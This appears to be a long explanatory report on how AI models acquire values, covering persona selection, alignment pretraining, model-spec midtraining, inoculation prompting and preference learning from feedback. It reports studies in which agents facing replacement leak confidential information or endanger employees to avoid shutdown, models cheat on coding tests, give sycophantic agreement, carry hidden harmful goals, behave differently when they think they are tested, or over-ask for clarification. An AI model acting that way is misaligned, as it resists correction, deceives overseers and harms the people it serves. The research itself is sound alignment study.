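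Wentworth recognised this problem. He hoped that feedback would be good enough to direct a model towards its concept of human values, but too noisy for the model to work out how the feedback was produced. He wrote that this window of feedback quality "may not even exist". He put the chance of success by this route at 10 to 20% if a network represented human values simply, and at about 10% overall. Since 2020, language models have become far better at predicting people, including those who rate answers, which probably narrows the window.

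### Selection among characters

*The Persona Selection Model*, published through the AI company Anthropic, offers an account of what the pointer selects. In pretraining, a language model learns to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional villains and robots. Later training selects and refines one of them, which Marks and colleagues call the Assistant. To predict the effect of a training example, they suggest asking what sort of character would give the example's answer to its question. Training on the example should make the Assistant more like that character.

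The strictest version of this idea treats fine-tuning as an application of Bayes' rule to characters. Suppose a model assigns prior probabilities of 0.9 to a careful programmer, 0.09 to a careless one and 0.01 to a malicious one. When asked for ordinary code, the three might give an answer with a hidden security flaw with probabilities of 0.001, 0.1 and 0.5. Training on one flawed answer would make the careless programmer the most probable, at about 60%. A second would raise the malicious programmer to about 74%. If the user had asked for flawed code in order to teach a class, all three programmers would be about equally likely to write it, so the probabilities would hardly change. This pattern matches the main results on emergent misalignment, although the numbers are invented.

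The account also fits some odder findings. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model learned to use archaic names for birds and then stated that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the late nineteenth century. They also gave Claude Opus 4 the start of a sentence about hiding its secret goal, and the model filled in the goal as making paperclips, a standard example in writing about dangerous AI. Anthropic's later training probably didn't reward an interest in paperclips, so the idea almost certainly came from pretraining text.

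Evidence from inside the models supports this. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracted internal directions for character traits from early stages of pretraining, and found that adding them to the finished model still changed how strongly it expressed those traits. In *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss*, Amram (2026) tested whether a model with only pretraining could detect a hidden motive. He instructed another model to harbour a secret desire to harm the user while acting helpfully, and filtered out any answers that looked suspicious. He then measured how probable the pretrained model found the remaining answers after a harmful description of the assistant and after a neutral one. Using sets of 30 answers, this comparison ranked a secretly harmful set above an ordinary one 94% of the time, where chance is 50%. When Amram asked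 GPT-4.1 directly which instructions lay behind each answer, it scored 48%.

Amram's result suggests that the pretrained model already associates subtle features of writing with particular kinds of character. The result comes from small models, though, and the method failed to distinguish a secret desire to harm from a secret desire for friendship when the models wrote only sequences of numbers.

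Other experiments fit the account less well. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers fine-tuned models on short stories about people. In some stories, helpful characters started talking about bees when someone told them not to do something, while dismissive characters talked about crows. In ordinary chats afterwards, the assistant adopted the helpful characters' habit about 50% of the time and the dismissive characters' habit about 10%. Marks and colleagues would expect roughly this preference for characters similar to the assistant. But pretraining text is unlikely to contain a type of person who is helpful and mentions bees when told "don't", so the training must have attached a new habit to an existing type. Habits of this kind can be harmful. When 100 of 6,000 stories showed a helpful character giving bad advice after an insult, the model gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations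 with rude users and in none with polite ones.

Later training can also change what the model writes outside the Assistant's replies. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user tossing a coin, where heads meant a harmless question about dice and tails meant a plan to poison a city's water. The model continued the user's message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across variations on this test, the pretrained version mostly gave the two outcomes about equal probability. Text prediction alone would not explain why the coin should land on the side that fits the Assistant's preferences.

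Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how complete their account is. They explain several apparent counterexamples, such as bizarre errors in arithmetic, as a model simulating a character badly. That may be right, but it makes the account harder to refute. They also expect that far more training after pretraining could give models goals that don't come from any character, although they had not noticed the account becoming less useful during 2025, when developers expanded this training considerably. It seems safest to assume that pretraining strongly influences which values a model learns easily, but doesn't restrict later training to a fixed set of them.

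### What models read about AI

The character that developers want is an AI system, so a model's beliefs about AI systems matter too. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by pretraining models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They trained one on ordinary web text. For another, they replaced documents that discussed AI or portrayed intelligent machines negatively, about 9% of the total, with other text. They then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it thousands of scenarios with two options, such as accepting a shutdown or avoiding it.

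The model trained on ordinary text picked the misaligned option 45% of the time, and the model trained without text about AI picked it 31% of the time. On a separate set of questions, the figures were 40% and 22%. Random choice would give 50%, so the first model leaned only weakly towards good conduct, and removing text about AI strengthened that leaning. Adding researcher-generated documents that showed AI systems behaving well had a much larger effect, reducing the rate from 45% to 9% on the first set of questions.

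Adding documents about misbehaving AI raised the rate of misaligned choices from 45% to 51% on the first set of questions but left it at 40% on the second. After all the models received the same later training, the model trained on these extra documents chose misaligned options less often than the model trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that seeing more bad behaviour early on may make that behaviour easier for later training to target. If so, removing all documents about misbehaving AI could sometimes be counterproductive.

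### Whose values the prior contains

This information comes from the people who wrote the text. Most of them wrote for other readers, and nobody asked them whether their work should help decide how an AI system treats strangers. They also weren't describing their values systematically. A novelist who writes a convincing murderer is not recommending murder, and someone who complains online about a colleague may usually like that colleague. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) warns that an assistant assembled from fragments of many speakers may value things that nobody intended.

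The people whose writing is in the pretraining data have very unequal influence on the model. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting whatever text it receives, so someone with 10,000 posts in the data affects it far more than someone with one, and a person who has never written anything online has almost no direct effect. Developers also change this balance when they decide which sources to keep or repeat.

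Suppose that, among people who approve calendar changes like the woman's, half want to protect the school run and half want free mornings. If those who want free mornings write about it four times as often, the calendar assistant may start with odds of four to one that she wants free mornings, when the right odds are even. A single clear answer from her could more than correct this error of two bits. But the error remains if the system acts without asking, or if feedback never covers the question.

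A character's background can also affect how strongly the character influences a model. In another experiment in *Story Imprinting*, the characters differed only in whether a mug, sweatshirt or diploma linked them to an elite university, such as Yale, or a less prestigious one. The assistant adopted the habits of the elite characters in 49.6% of conversations and those of the others in 21.7%. Moral views also transferred. When the elite characters argued for protecting future generations and the others argued for helping people alive today, 54.8% of the model's free-form answers favoured future generations, compared with 27.5% when the researchers assigned the universities at random.

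The researchers don't know why this happens. The stories mentioned the university objects far more often than normal fiction would, and multiple-choice questions about charities gave a less clear result, because training on the randomly assigned stories had already moved the model a long way towards favouring future generations. The experiment used fine-tuning, so it doesn't measure the influence of elite graduates in pretraining. But it suggests that counting whose text is in the training data would not fully show whose values a model learns, because the model may generalise more from some people than from others who said the same kind of thing equally often.

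## How written reasons change what a model learns from the same examples

A single sentence from the woman, "I take my son to school at 8.30", could give the calendar assistant the information that her twenty approvals lacked, if the assistant treats it as true and applies it to later requests.

AI developers now write guidance of this kind, often at great length, in model specifications, also called constitutions, which describe how a model should behave and sometimes why. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls its specification the company's formal framework for model behaviour. Developers typically teach a model its specification by fine-tuning it on conversations in which an assistant behaves as the document requires. But these conversations usually show what the assistant did without the reasons, so the examples again fit several rules. A published specification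 is therefore weak evidence about what a model has learned. Chan argues in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* that developers should also report how closely their models follow their specifications.

### From a specification to training documents

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, tested a way of teaching the reasons separately. They first wrote a specification and generated varied documents discussing it. In the next step, midtraining, they trained a model on those documents, much as in pretraining, to teach it what the specification requires and why. They then fine-tuned the model on demonstrations.

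The documents don't look like conversations with an assistant. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) make similar ones about AI clerks who assign crews to trading ships. One of their prompts is for an incident report on a ship that ran aground, in which investigators find that a clerk failed to record a check on the crew's skill. The model that writes the draft then criticises and rewrites it, and the result is checked again for mistakes about the rules. Baines and colleagues mix these documents with an equal amount of ordinary pretraining text.

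### One set of cheeses, two values

In Li and colleagues' simplest experiment, the demonstrations were chats in which an assistant expressed preferences about cheese, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie. These preferences might come from valuing affordable things, from an attachment to American things, or from nothing more than a taste in cheese.

Li and colleagues wrote two specifications, one explaining the preferences by affordability and the other by pro-American values. Starting with two copies of Llama 3.1 8B that had only been through pretraining, they trained each on documents about a different specification. They then fine-tuned both copies identically on the cheese chats.

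The models generalised differently. The model trained on the affordability documents consistently preferred cheaper and more accessible items in areas such as art, transport and fashion, none of which appeared in the cheese data. The model trained on the pro-American documents endorsed more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Li and colleagues repeated the training with four random seeds. They also fine-tuned versions on general instruction data without the cheese chats. These versions expressed the intended values less strongly in the new areas than the models trained on both the documents and the chats.

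The cheese chats can't distinguish affordability from patriotism, but they may have helped by showing that the assistant has a preference, while the documents indicated which value explains it. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that after reading the affordability documents, a model assigns a probability of 0.3 to the assistant valuing affordability, 0.01 to it valuing American things, 0.01 to it merely liking these cheeses, and 0.68 to it having no preference. Each cheese choice has a probability of 0.9 under the first three hypotheses and 0.5 under the last. Ten choices then raise the probability of affordability to about 93%. Its odds against American values stay at 30 to 1, where the documents put them, but the choices nearly eliminate the possibility that the assistant has no preference.

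This result clearly shows that written reasons can settle an ambiguity, but the case was easy. Li and colleagues wrote each specification to explain the preferences in the chats, and nothing in the chats contradicted it.

### Agents facing replacement

Li and colleagues also tested the method on higher-stakes behaviour. In these tests, a model works as a company's email agent and reads messages indicating that it may be replaced. It can try to prevent this by, for example, leaking confidential information or putting an employee in danger. These situations were very different from the demonstrations, because the fine-tuning data contained only short conversations with a single question and answer.

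The specification for this experiment gave reasons for accepting replacement. It explained how fear of being shut down can distort judgement, and why a model with limited knowledge should distrust the thought that a good end justifies harmful means. It also drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. For comparison, Li and colleagues fine-tuned models on demonstrations with written reasoning before each answer, a method based on one stage of OpenAI's deliberative alignment.

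| Model | Before either method | Demonstrations with written reasoning | Documents and demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

These figures are the average share of harmful actions. Documents alone and demonstrations alone both did much worse than the two combined. Documents followed by demonstrations without written reasoning also did better than demonstrations with written reasoning. This could help developers who read a model's reasoning to check for bad intentions, because training directly on the reasoning may make it a less reliable guide.

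Part of the advantage is that the model needs fewer demonstrations. Li and colleagues kept the documents at 41 million tokens and varied the number of demonstrations from 1,250 to 80,000. With the documents, Qwen2.5-32B needed about a fortieth as many demonstrations to reach a comparable result. Qwen3-32B needed about a sixtieth as many when the demonstrations had no written reasoning, and about a tenth as many when they did.

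The advantage can disappear, however. After training on enough demonstrations with written reasoning, Qwen3-32B took almost no harmful actions, with or without the documents. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method might add little when developers train heavily on reasoning, but a test on which both methods score nearly perfectly can't show which is better.

These scenarios derive from Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, in which every situation was simulated. A model misbehaved less when it said it was in a test and more when it said the situation was real. If documents about replacement make such tests easier to recognise, some of the improvement shown by a low score might not carry over to real work.

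### Bare rules, reasons and sub-rules

Developers disagree about what a specification should contain. Li and colleagues connect OpenAI's approach with clear rules and Anthropic's with values and judgement. Someone who knows why a rule exists can work out what to do in a case the rule doesn't mention. But values can be vague, and a longer list of rules leaves less open to interpretation.

One experiment compared three specifications built on the same five rules. The first gave only the rules, the second added the reasons for each, and the third instead added enough detailed sub-rules to match the second in length. The amount of training data was the same for all three. Both additions reduced harmful actions in the replacement tests.

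Reasons worked better than sub-rules against one failure, in which a model reinterprets its own safety rules to justify a harmful action. With bare rules, this happened in 20% of cases for Qwen2.5-32B. Sub-rules reduced it to 12% and reasons to 2%. For Qwen3-32B, the figures were 6% with bare rules, 2% with sub-rules and 0% with reasons.

A bare rule such as "protect confidential information" is consistent with several aims, including protecting the company and protecting the agent's own access to its files. Giving the reason for the rule excludes some of these aims directly. Adding sub-rules excludes them only in the cases the sub-rules mention, though a long enough list can cover many of the cases that matter. The experiment doesn't show that a specification containing only reasons would be best, because the version with reasons kept all five rules.

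### OpenAI's negative result

In March 2026, two months before Li and colleagues published, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported much less encouraging results. It used documents from Tice and colleagues, who had greatly reduced misaligned choices by adding stories of well-behaved AI systems to the pretraining data.

Tice and colleagues made these documents from 2,671 of their test questions, with about 2,800 per question in which an AI system chose well and a similar number in which one chose badly. The documents were written as news articles, research papers, textbook chapters, science fiction and film plots, and included the system's reasons for avoiding the alternative. Making the documents about 1% of the training text was enough to produce the improvement they found. Misaligned choices fell from 40% to 6% even on questions for which they had written no documents.

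The effect also lasted through ordinary chat training. When Tice and colleagues instructed the models after that training to be helpful, honest and harmless, the one trained on good examples chose the misaligned option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on unaltered web text. Adding the documents only in the last tenth of pretraining, before the model learned to chat, gave most of the benefit.

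OpenAI made three versions of a model about the size of its o4-mini. It trained one on 230,000 of the documents about good behaviour, one on the same number about bad behaviour, and one on neither. All three then went through reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions. OpenAI left out safety training so that it would not obscure the effect of the documents.

On multiple-choice questions like those of Tice and colleagues, the three versions scored in the expected order, but the gaps were smaller. That order did not hold on more realistic chat tests, which covered following OpenAI's specification and avoiding deception in situations taken from ChatGPT conversations. The version trained on documents about bad behaviour did about as well on most of these tests as the one trained on documents about good behaviour, and better on one designed to measure concern for human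 wellbeing. Both did at least as well as the version trained without such documents. When the models worked as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly.

OpenAI hypothesises that reading about either kind of behaviour may make the whole subject more prominent to the model, which could help it learn good conduct later. If so, the documents in this experiment made the subject more prominent without determining which way the model would generalise.

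### Whether the two studies tested the same thing

The two sets of results conflict less than they first seem to, because the experiments used different kinds of documents and followed them with different training. Li and colleagues' documents explained the principles behind demonstrations that the model would see next. OpenAI's documents were stories about various AI systems, and the training that followed rewarded correct answers to problems in subjects like mathematics, without demonstrating the behaviour in the stories. Li and colleagues found that documents alone were far less effective than documents with demonstrations, so a weak effect in OpenAI's experiment is roughly what one would expect from their results.

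A shortage of documents is a less convincing explanation, because OpenAI used about 340 million tokens, eight times as many as Li and colleagues used in their tests of agents. OpenAI acknowledges, however, that this may still have been too few for its purpose.

Timing may matter as well. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* compared models trained on short first-person reflections on a constitution throughout pretraining with models trained on the same reflections only near the end. Early reflections made models follow the constitution better and changed which values they ranked highest. Late reflections had little effect on how well models followed the constitution and did not change their highest-ranked values. In unfamiliar moral dilemmas, the advantage of starting early was about 4 percentage points for a small model and 19 for a larger one with more training. But late reflections still made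 models resist attempts to trick them into harmful answers, and Tice and colleagues also found late documents effective. The best time to add such text seems to depend on what developers want it to change.

OpenAI ran a more severe test than Li and colleagues did of whether the effect survives a large amount of later training for a different purpose. Evidence on this is mixed. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) found that the advantage of documents about compassion for animals disappeared after 5,000 examples of unrelated instruction training. But Baines and colleagues cite Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, as evidence that documents about Anthropic's constitution can improve how agents behave in unfamiliar tests, and that the improvement can last through reinforcement learning.

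### When the examples contradict the reasons

The cheese chats never contradicted the written reasons, but real training data contain mistakes. Baines and colleagues studied the effect of such mistakes, using models of up to 110 billion parameters. In their invented world, an AI clerk can choose crews by the rules of a charter, which shares work fairly among qualified crews, or choose the cheapest crew. They trained models on documents about one motive or the other, then fine-tuned them on 8,192 decisions for which both motives led to the same choice.

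When trained on these ambiguous decisions, the models learned whichever motive their documents described, as in the cheese experiment. When the motives later conflicted, the largest model followed the charter 90% of the time after reading about the charter, and chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time after reading about profit. Baines and colleagues then replaced 164 of the decisions, or 2%, with ones that favoured the opposite motive. Charter-following fell to 13%, and profit-seeking in the other model fell to 46%.

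They describe this as brittleness, and for a developer it is, but a perfect Bayesian learner would also reverse its conclusion. If the documents gave odds of a million to one in favour of the charter, and each contrary decision counted nine to one against it, seven such decisions would reverse the odds. The learner should keep favouring the charter only if it has reason to think the contrary decisions might share a common error. If there were a 10% chance that all 164 came from one faulty program, together they would count only about nine to one against the charter, and the odds would still favour it. Developers who want written reasons to outweigh bad examples therefore have to give the model some grounds for doubting the examples.

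The failure would also be hard to notice. The model with 2% contrary decisions discussed the charter and claimed to prefer following rules about as often as the model without them, although it now usually chose the cheapest crew.

Baines and colleagues also tested rules that appeared only in the documents. They fine-tuned models on correct decisions involving five of the charter's seven clauses and then tested the other two. The documents raised correct use of these two clauses from 19% to 53% in the largest model, and from 26% to 37% in a model with 27 billion parameters. That is a real gain, but a developer could hardly rely on it. The gain shrank when the researchers removed worked examples of the two clauses from the documents, leaving only descriptions. In another test with an invented programming language, fine-tuning models on some of the language's rules made them less likely to use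 the others.

Reinforcement learning weakened the effect of the documents too. After ordinary fine-tuning on the ambiguous decisions, charter documents made a 34% difference to another model's choices, but after reinforcement learning without written reasoning the difference was only 8%. The model had still kept the information. When allowed to reason in writing, it sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then chose the cheapest crew anyway.

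These results mostly come from one artificial task, with a single training run for each combination of settings. Baines and colleagues copied published methods, and they expect that leading AI companies have better ones.

### A trial on Gemini 3 Flash

A team at Google DeepMind adapted Li and colleagues' method to Gemini 3 Flash, a commercial model. The team started from a list of desirable traits and generated two kinds of training data. The first was forum threads, emails, blog posts and research papers describing a world in which Gemini has these traits, and the second was chats in which it displays them.

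The team then tested the model in situations unlike the training chats. In one test, the model acted as a therapist while another model played a client who tried to make it endorse delusions. In others, the model worked as an agent under pressure to break rules, or faced another model that tried for five turns to make it violate a particular trait.

Fine-tuning on the chats improved results on every safety test, mildly on some and significantly on others. The documents helped on most of the tests and often added to the effect of the chats. But the team got no positive results from the documents for many weeks, and the documents often severely damaged the model's general abilities. Starting from a model without chat training seemed to help.

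The documents were much better than the chats at teaching the model to list the intended values when asked. Early versions could list these values before they reliably acted on them. Baines and colleagues found the same gap between knowledge and behaviour, so asking a model to state its values is a poor test of whether written reasons have worked.

The team's mistakes also show how sensible examples can teach the wrong rule. To teach good judgement about when to act, it wrote chats in which the model asked for clarification of unclear requests. The model learned to ask for clarification all the time, even in response to "What is 1+1?". The data contained too few clear requests, so "always ask" fitted the examples as well as "ask when the request is unclear". The most effective trait document explained when a trait should give way to another and when not to apply it. The team did not isolate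 the effect of adding these explanations, so the advice to include them is an informed guess.

### Asking for the behaviour that developers don't want

A reason can also go into the training example, as it did in the innocent requests for insecure code. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) turned this into a general method in *Inoculation Prompting*. Developers keep a bad answer in the training data but change the prompt to ask explicitly for the bad behaviour. After training, they use prompts without that request.

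Suppose a model would normally cheat on 1% of coding problems, but on 80% if asked to. Without the request, a training answer that cheats carries about 6.6 bits of surprise (log₂ 100), and training on it makes the model more likely to cheat. With the request, the same answer carries only about 0.3 bits, so the model has little left to learn from it, and the answer is poor evidence of the assistant's character.

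Wichers and colleagues tried the method in four settings:

- They trained a model entirely on solutions to coding problems that passed the visible test by cheating. With two of four inoculation prompts, it ended up writing more correct solutions than it had before training, probably because it still learned correct syntax and how to follow instructions.
- They trained a model to judge the tone of restaurant reviews, using data in which reviews that mentioned ambience were always positive. Telling it during training to give such reviews higher scores recovered most of the accuracy that the false pattern would otherwise have cost when the researchers reversed it.
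- They trained a model on arithmetic conversations in which the user was always right. Prompts stating that the user was right made the model less likely to agree with wrong answers later, usually with a small loss of accuracy on the task itself.
- They trained a model on persuasive but abusive replies from an internet forum. Four of five prompts asking for abuse made its later replies less abusive than those of a model that received a safety instruction only after training.

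The prompts that drew out the unwanted behaviour most strongly before training generally worked best during training. The correlation ranged from 0.57 to 0.90 in four of the five cases. In the fifth, the model had not yet learned to follow instructions, so none of the prompts made it cheat, and comparing their effects before training could not help choose among them.

Small changes in wording could have a large effect. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked well in the arithmetic setting, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made it much less effective. As with contrasting examples, developers have to know which behaviour they want to exclude. The researchers could write a helpful prompt about ambience because they had put the false pattern there themselves, and prompts that named a different feature, such as food, did much worse.

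A more serious limit is that the model may still learn the behaviour but link it to certain prompts. A separate 2025 paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting*, trained models on insecure code with an instruction to be a malicious, evil assistant. The models showed almost no wider misalignment with ordinary prompts, but telling them that they were evil easily brought it back. An instruction that only mentioned writing secure or insecure code also brought some of it back. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) likewise found that inoculated models gave misaligned answers under harmless instructions. A developer who tested such a model only with its usual prompt could easily conclude that the problem had gone.

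Background documents do not seem to be a ready substitute for the changed prompt. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) found that fine-tuning models on synthetic documents did not protect them from the broad misalignment that can follow from learning to earn rewards by cheating.

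## How feedback and well-chosen questions narrow the choice

When examples and written reasons still leave the calendar assistant unsure what its user wants, it can ask her or learn from how she reacts to its proposals. Feedback has an advantage over examples that developers collect in advance, because the system can find the cases where its candidate rules disagree and ask about those.

### What a learner can infer from each kind of feedback

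*The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* (Kirk, Bean and colleagues, 2023) surveys 95 papers that use human feedback to shape language models. Raters in these studies usually compare two answers, though some compare as many as nine. Researchers also collect ratings, written comments and edited answers.

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) describes all of these as choices from a set of options, so the same act can be strong or weak evidence depending on what else the person could have done. If the woman picks 2 o'clock over 9 o'clock for a dentist's appointment, the assistant learns which of the two times she prefers, but not how strongly she prefers it or whether either time suits her.

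A correction usually gives the learner more information. If she drags a meeting from 9 to 11, she has chosen 11 over every other time that day, including 9. Similarly, when someone pushes a robot's arm off its path, the learner can assume that the new path is at least as good as the paths that other pushes would have produced. This assumption fails if the person stopped correcting because continuing was too much trouble.

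A rating can show how strong a preference is, which a single comparison cannot. Kirk and colleagues cite two studies, from 2017 and 2018, that found ratings more useful than comparisons. But a learner has to account for how each person uses the scale, since one rater's 6 may be another's 8.

When a person gives a reason, the learner can rule out every generalisation that conflicts with it. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* treats an instruction as standing for all the courses of action that fit it, so a vague instruction rules out very little. For example, "Keep my day sensible" would not rule out any of the three calendar rules.

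In theory, a hand-written reward, such as "one point for every free hour before noon", is the most complete kind of feedback because it assigns a score to every case, including some that its author never considered.

### The comparison formula

Most reward models learn from comparisons with the Bradley–Terry formula:

*P*(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(*r*(B) − *r*(A)))

Here *r*(A) and *r*(B) are the scores of the two answers. If the scores are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of being chosen. If one answer leads by 1 point, its chance is 73%. Training adjusts the scores until the formula gives the recorded choices the highest possible probability. The formula is the noisy-rationality model of choice again, with two options and the noise set to 1.

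As with rewards inferred from behaviour, adding the same number to every score doesn't change how the answers compare, so a reward model can't learn from comparisons alone whether the better of two answers is good. Kirk and colleagues note that researchers rarely let raters answer "neither", which may be a particular problem when raters are judging harm.

The formula also assumes that each answer has a single score, regardless of which answer it is compared with or who is judging. One testable consequence is that if people prefer A to B three times out of four, and B to C three times out of four, they should prefer A to C nine times out of ten. Real preferences sometimes run in a circle, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A, which no set of scores can reproduce. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains that such circles arise when different qualities decide different comparisons.

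### Choosing a question by its expected information

A learner's uncertainty about which rule is right can be measured in bits:

*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

where the sum runs over the probabilities *p* of the candidates. With free mornings at 0.6, long blocks at 0.3 and the school run at 0.1, the calendar assistant's uncertainty is 1.30 bits. The expected information from a question is this figure minus the average uncertainty that will remain after the answer.

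Suppose the assistant asks, "Would you mind a meeting at 11 if it left the rest of your day clear?" She would mind if she wants free mornings, but not under either of the other rules. She has a 60% chance of saying yes, which would leave only free mornings and no uncertainty. If she says no, long blocks has a probability of 0.75 and the school run 0.25, which leaves 0.81 bits of uncertainty. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.32 bits, so the question reduces uncertainty by an average of 0.97 bits.

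Asking "Do you have to be somewhere else at 8.30?" would distinguish the school-run rule from the other two. The question provides only 0.47 bits of expected information, because the assistant can already predict that the answer will probably be no. Asking whether to move another 8.30 meeting to 4 in the afternoon would provide no information, because all three rules predict the same answer.

These figures assume that she never makes mistakes. If 10% of her answers are mistakes, the first question provides 0.51 bits of information and the second provides 0.21.

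Asking her why she approved the earlier changes could supply the full 1.30 bits at once, if she knows the reason and the assistant understands it. Her answer could also reveal a reason that isn't among the three candidates, such as a car she shares with a neighbour. The calculation doesn't include this benefit, because it measures uncertainty only among candidates the learner already has. It also leaves out the stakes, so a question about the colour of calendar entries can score as highly as one about a child waiting at a school gate.

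### Finding out what the teaching left open

Learners usually choose questions based on their current beliefs, so a learner that is confident but wrong about something is unlikely to ask about it. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) addresses this problem for robots that learn from demonstrations.

In their example, a person shows a robot arm how to carry a mug of coffee across a cluttered table. The mug stays upright every time, but its distance from a laptop varies. The person may not care about the laptop, or may have been too busy keeping the mug level to think about it. The demonstrations can't show which, as the same team's earlier *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) explains. In their model, a feature affects the demonstrations according to its importance multiplied by the attention the person pays to it, so the demonstrations look the same whichever of the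 two is zero. This is a small version of the problem of dividing behaviour into a planner and a reward function.

The robot can still detect that something is missing. It measures how much each feature varies across the demonstrations, then compares that variation with what simulated demonstrators produce when they do or do not aim for the feature. A language model selects the features that could matter for the task, so that the robot doesn't ask about irrelevant ones, such as its distance from an apple.

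The robot then revises its beliefs about how much each feature matters. It keeps what it learned about the features the person handled consistently, discards what it learned about the neglected ones, and assumes that irrelevant ones barely matter. Nearly all the remaining uncertainty is about the neglected features, so when the robot looks for the most informative pair of movements to compare, it finds pairs that differ in those features. It can also tell the person what it is unsure about and ask them to concentrate on that.

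Merker and colleagues tested the method in two simulated scenes with 20 combinations of neglected features. They scored each robot by the true reward of the movements it ranked highest. After five questions, the robot scored 13.0% higher with the revised beliefs than with ordinary question selection, and after ten it scored 11.3% higher. The largest gap, 30.8%, came after four questions in one of the 20 combinations. Much of the gain seems to come from discarding the misleading beliefs.

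In a study with 12 people, the revised beliefs and the explanations each improved the result after ten questions by about the same amount, and using both worked best. But the researchers told participants what goal to teach the robot, simulated the faulty demonstrations, and gave the system the correct list of neglected features. The study therefore shows that targeted questions help people convey a goal they have been given. It did not test whether the robot could find gaps in the participants' own teaching, or whether the questions would bring out what they themselves wanted.

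Explanations also have a drawback. In simulations with one neglected feature, robots that used explanations improved quickly and then got worse. Answers about the laptop alone don't show how to weigh distance from the laptop against keeping the mug upright. One participant raised the same difficulty, unsure how much priority to give the named feature.

The method depends on having the right features. A calendar assistant that recorded only the time of day and the gaps between meetings could ask excellent questions about both and never find out that the user's choices depend on the school run.

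### A written reward as evidence

A written reward is also incomplete evidence of what its designer wants. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, whose robot has to reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass. She expects only grass and dirt paths, so her reward doesn't account for lava. A robot that maximises the reward as written may drive into lava.

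Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose that the robot treat the written reward as an observation about what Alice wants. They assume that a designer is more likely to write a reward if it leads to good behaviour in the situations she has in mind:

*P*(written reward | true reward *r*) ∝ exp(*β* × *V*(*r*))

Here *V*(*r*) is the true reward a robot would be expected to earn in those situations by following the written reward, and *β* represents how good the designer is at writing rewards.

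Suppose the robot considers two candidates for Alice's true wishes. They agree about grass and dirt, but one gives lava a value of 0 and the other −10. No map that Alice had in mind contains lava, so both candidates make her written reward equally likely. That reward therefore doesn't change the robot's odds between them, even if she wrote a 0 next to "lava" without thinking. People interpret ordinary language in a similar way. "Some of the apples are red" suggests that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant all would probably have said so.

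The robot then has to act on its uncertainty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had it draw a sample of candidate rewards and choose the route whose lowest score across the sample was highest. In their grid worlds, robots that did this entered lava less often than robots that followed the written reward literally. The method helped even when the robot had no category for lava and saw only 50 numbers describing each square. Both kinds of robot did worse when the written reward relied on a classifier trained to recognise only grass, dirt and targets, because the classifier could mistake lava for a target.

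This caution would also make the robot avoid unfamiliar things that are good, such as a pot of gold, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest using its uncertainty to decide what to ask the designer next. The method also needs a prior that includes something close to the true reward. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) points out that the candidates for the true reward can include rewards the designer could not have written, which helps when what she wants is more complicated than the rewards she can write.

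Designers can make their intentions clearer by writing more than one reward. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), the designer writes a separate reward for each training situation, and the learner combines them as independent pieces of evidence. Each reward only has to work in its own situation, so the designer doesn't need one that works in all of them. These rewards would provide no information about lava, however, unless one of the situations contained it.

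### When several people answer

The comparison formula assumes one set of scores, but developers usually pool answers from many raters. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's answers but isn't among the reward model's inputs. It could be a rater's income, the day of the week or the instructions the rater received.

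Ordinary preference learning provably ranks options by their Borda count, a voting rule, if it has unlimited data, randomly chosen pairs and a reward model that can give any score to any option. This version of the Borda count is the average probability that people prefer an option to another one.

Suppose a company of 100 people needs a default rule for its calendar assistant. Sixty employees like free mornings best, then long blocks, then free Fridays. The other forty like long blocks best, then free Fridays, then free mornings.

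| Option | Share preferring it to free mornings | Share preferring it to long blocks | Share preferring it to free Fridays | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free mornings | – | 60% | 60% | 0.6 |
| Long blocks | 40% | – | 100% | **0.7** |
| Free Fridays | 40% | 0% | – | 0.2 |

Free mornings is the first choice of 60% of employees and beats each of the other options in a direct vote, but the reward model gives long blocks the highest score. With the score for free Fridays set to 0, the fitted scores are about 1.24 for free mornings and 1.55 for long blocks. The formula predicts from these scores that 58% of employees prefer long blocks to free mornings, but 60% actually prefer free mornings. More answers from the same people would not correct this error.

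Free Fridays are nobody's first choice, yet if developers removed that option, free mornings would win. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that adding similar options can also change the winner of a Borda count. Developers therefore influence the result when they decide which answers raters compare. Raters can also influence it by misreporting their preferences. If the sixty employees pretended to like long blocks least, free mornings would win with a count of 0.6.

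The pooled choice isn't necessarily bad. Everyone ranks long blocks first or second, and *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes the Borda winner as a compromise that no group strongly objects to. A more serious problem is that comparisons don't record how much an outcome matters to each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot for American students, most of them from well-off families. Most users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college, so the chatbot learns to mention it less.

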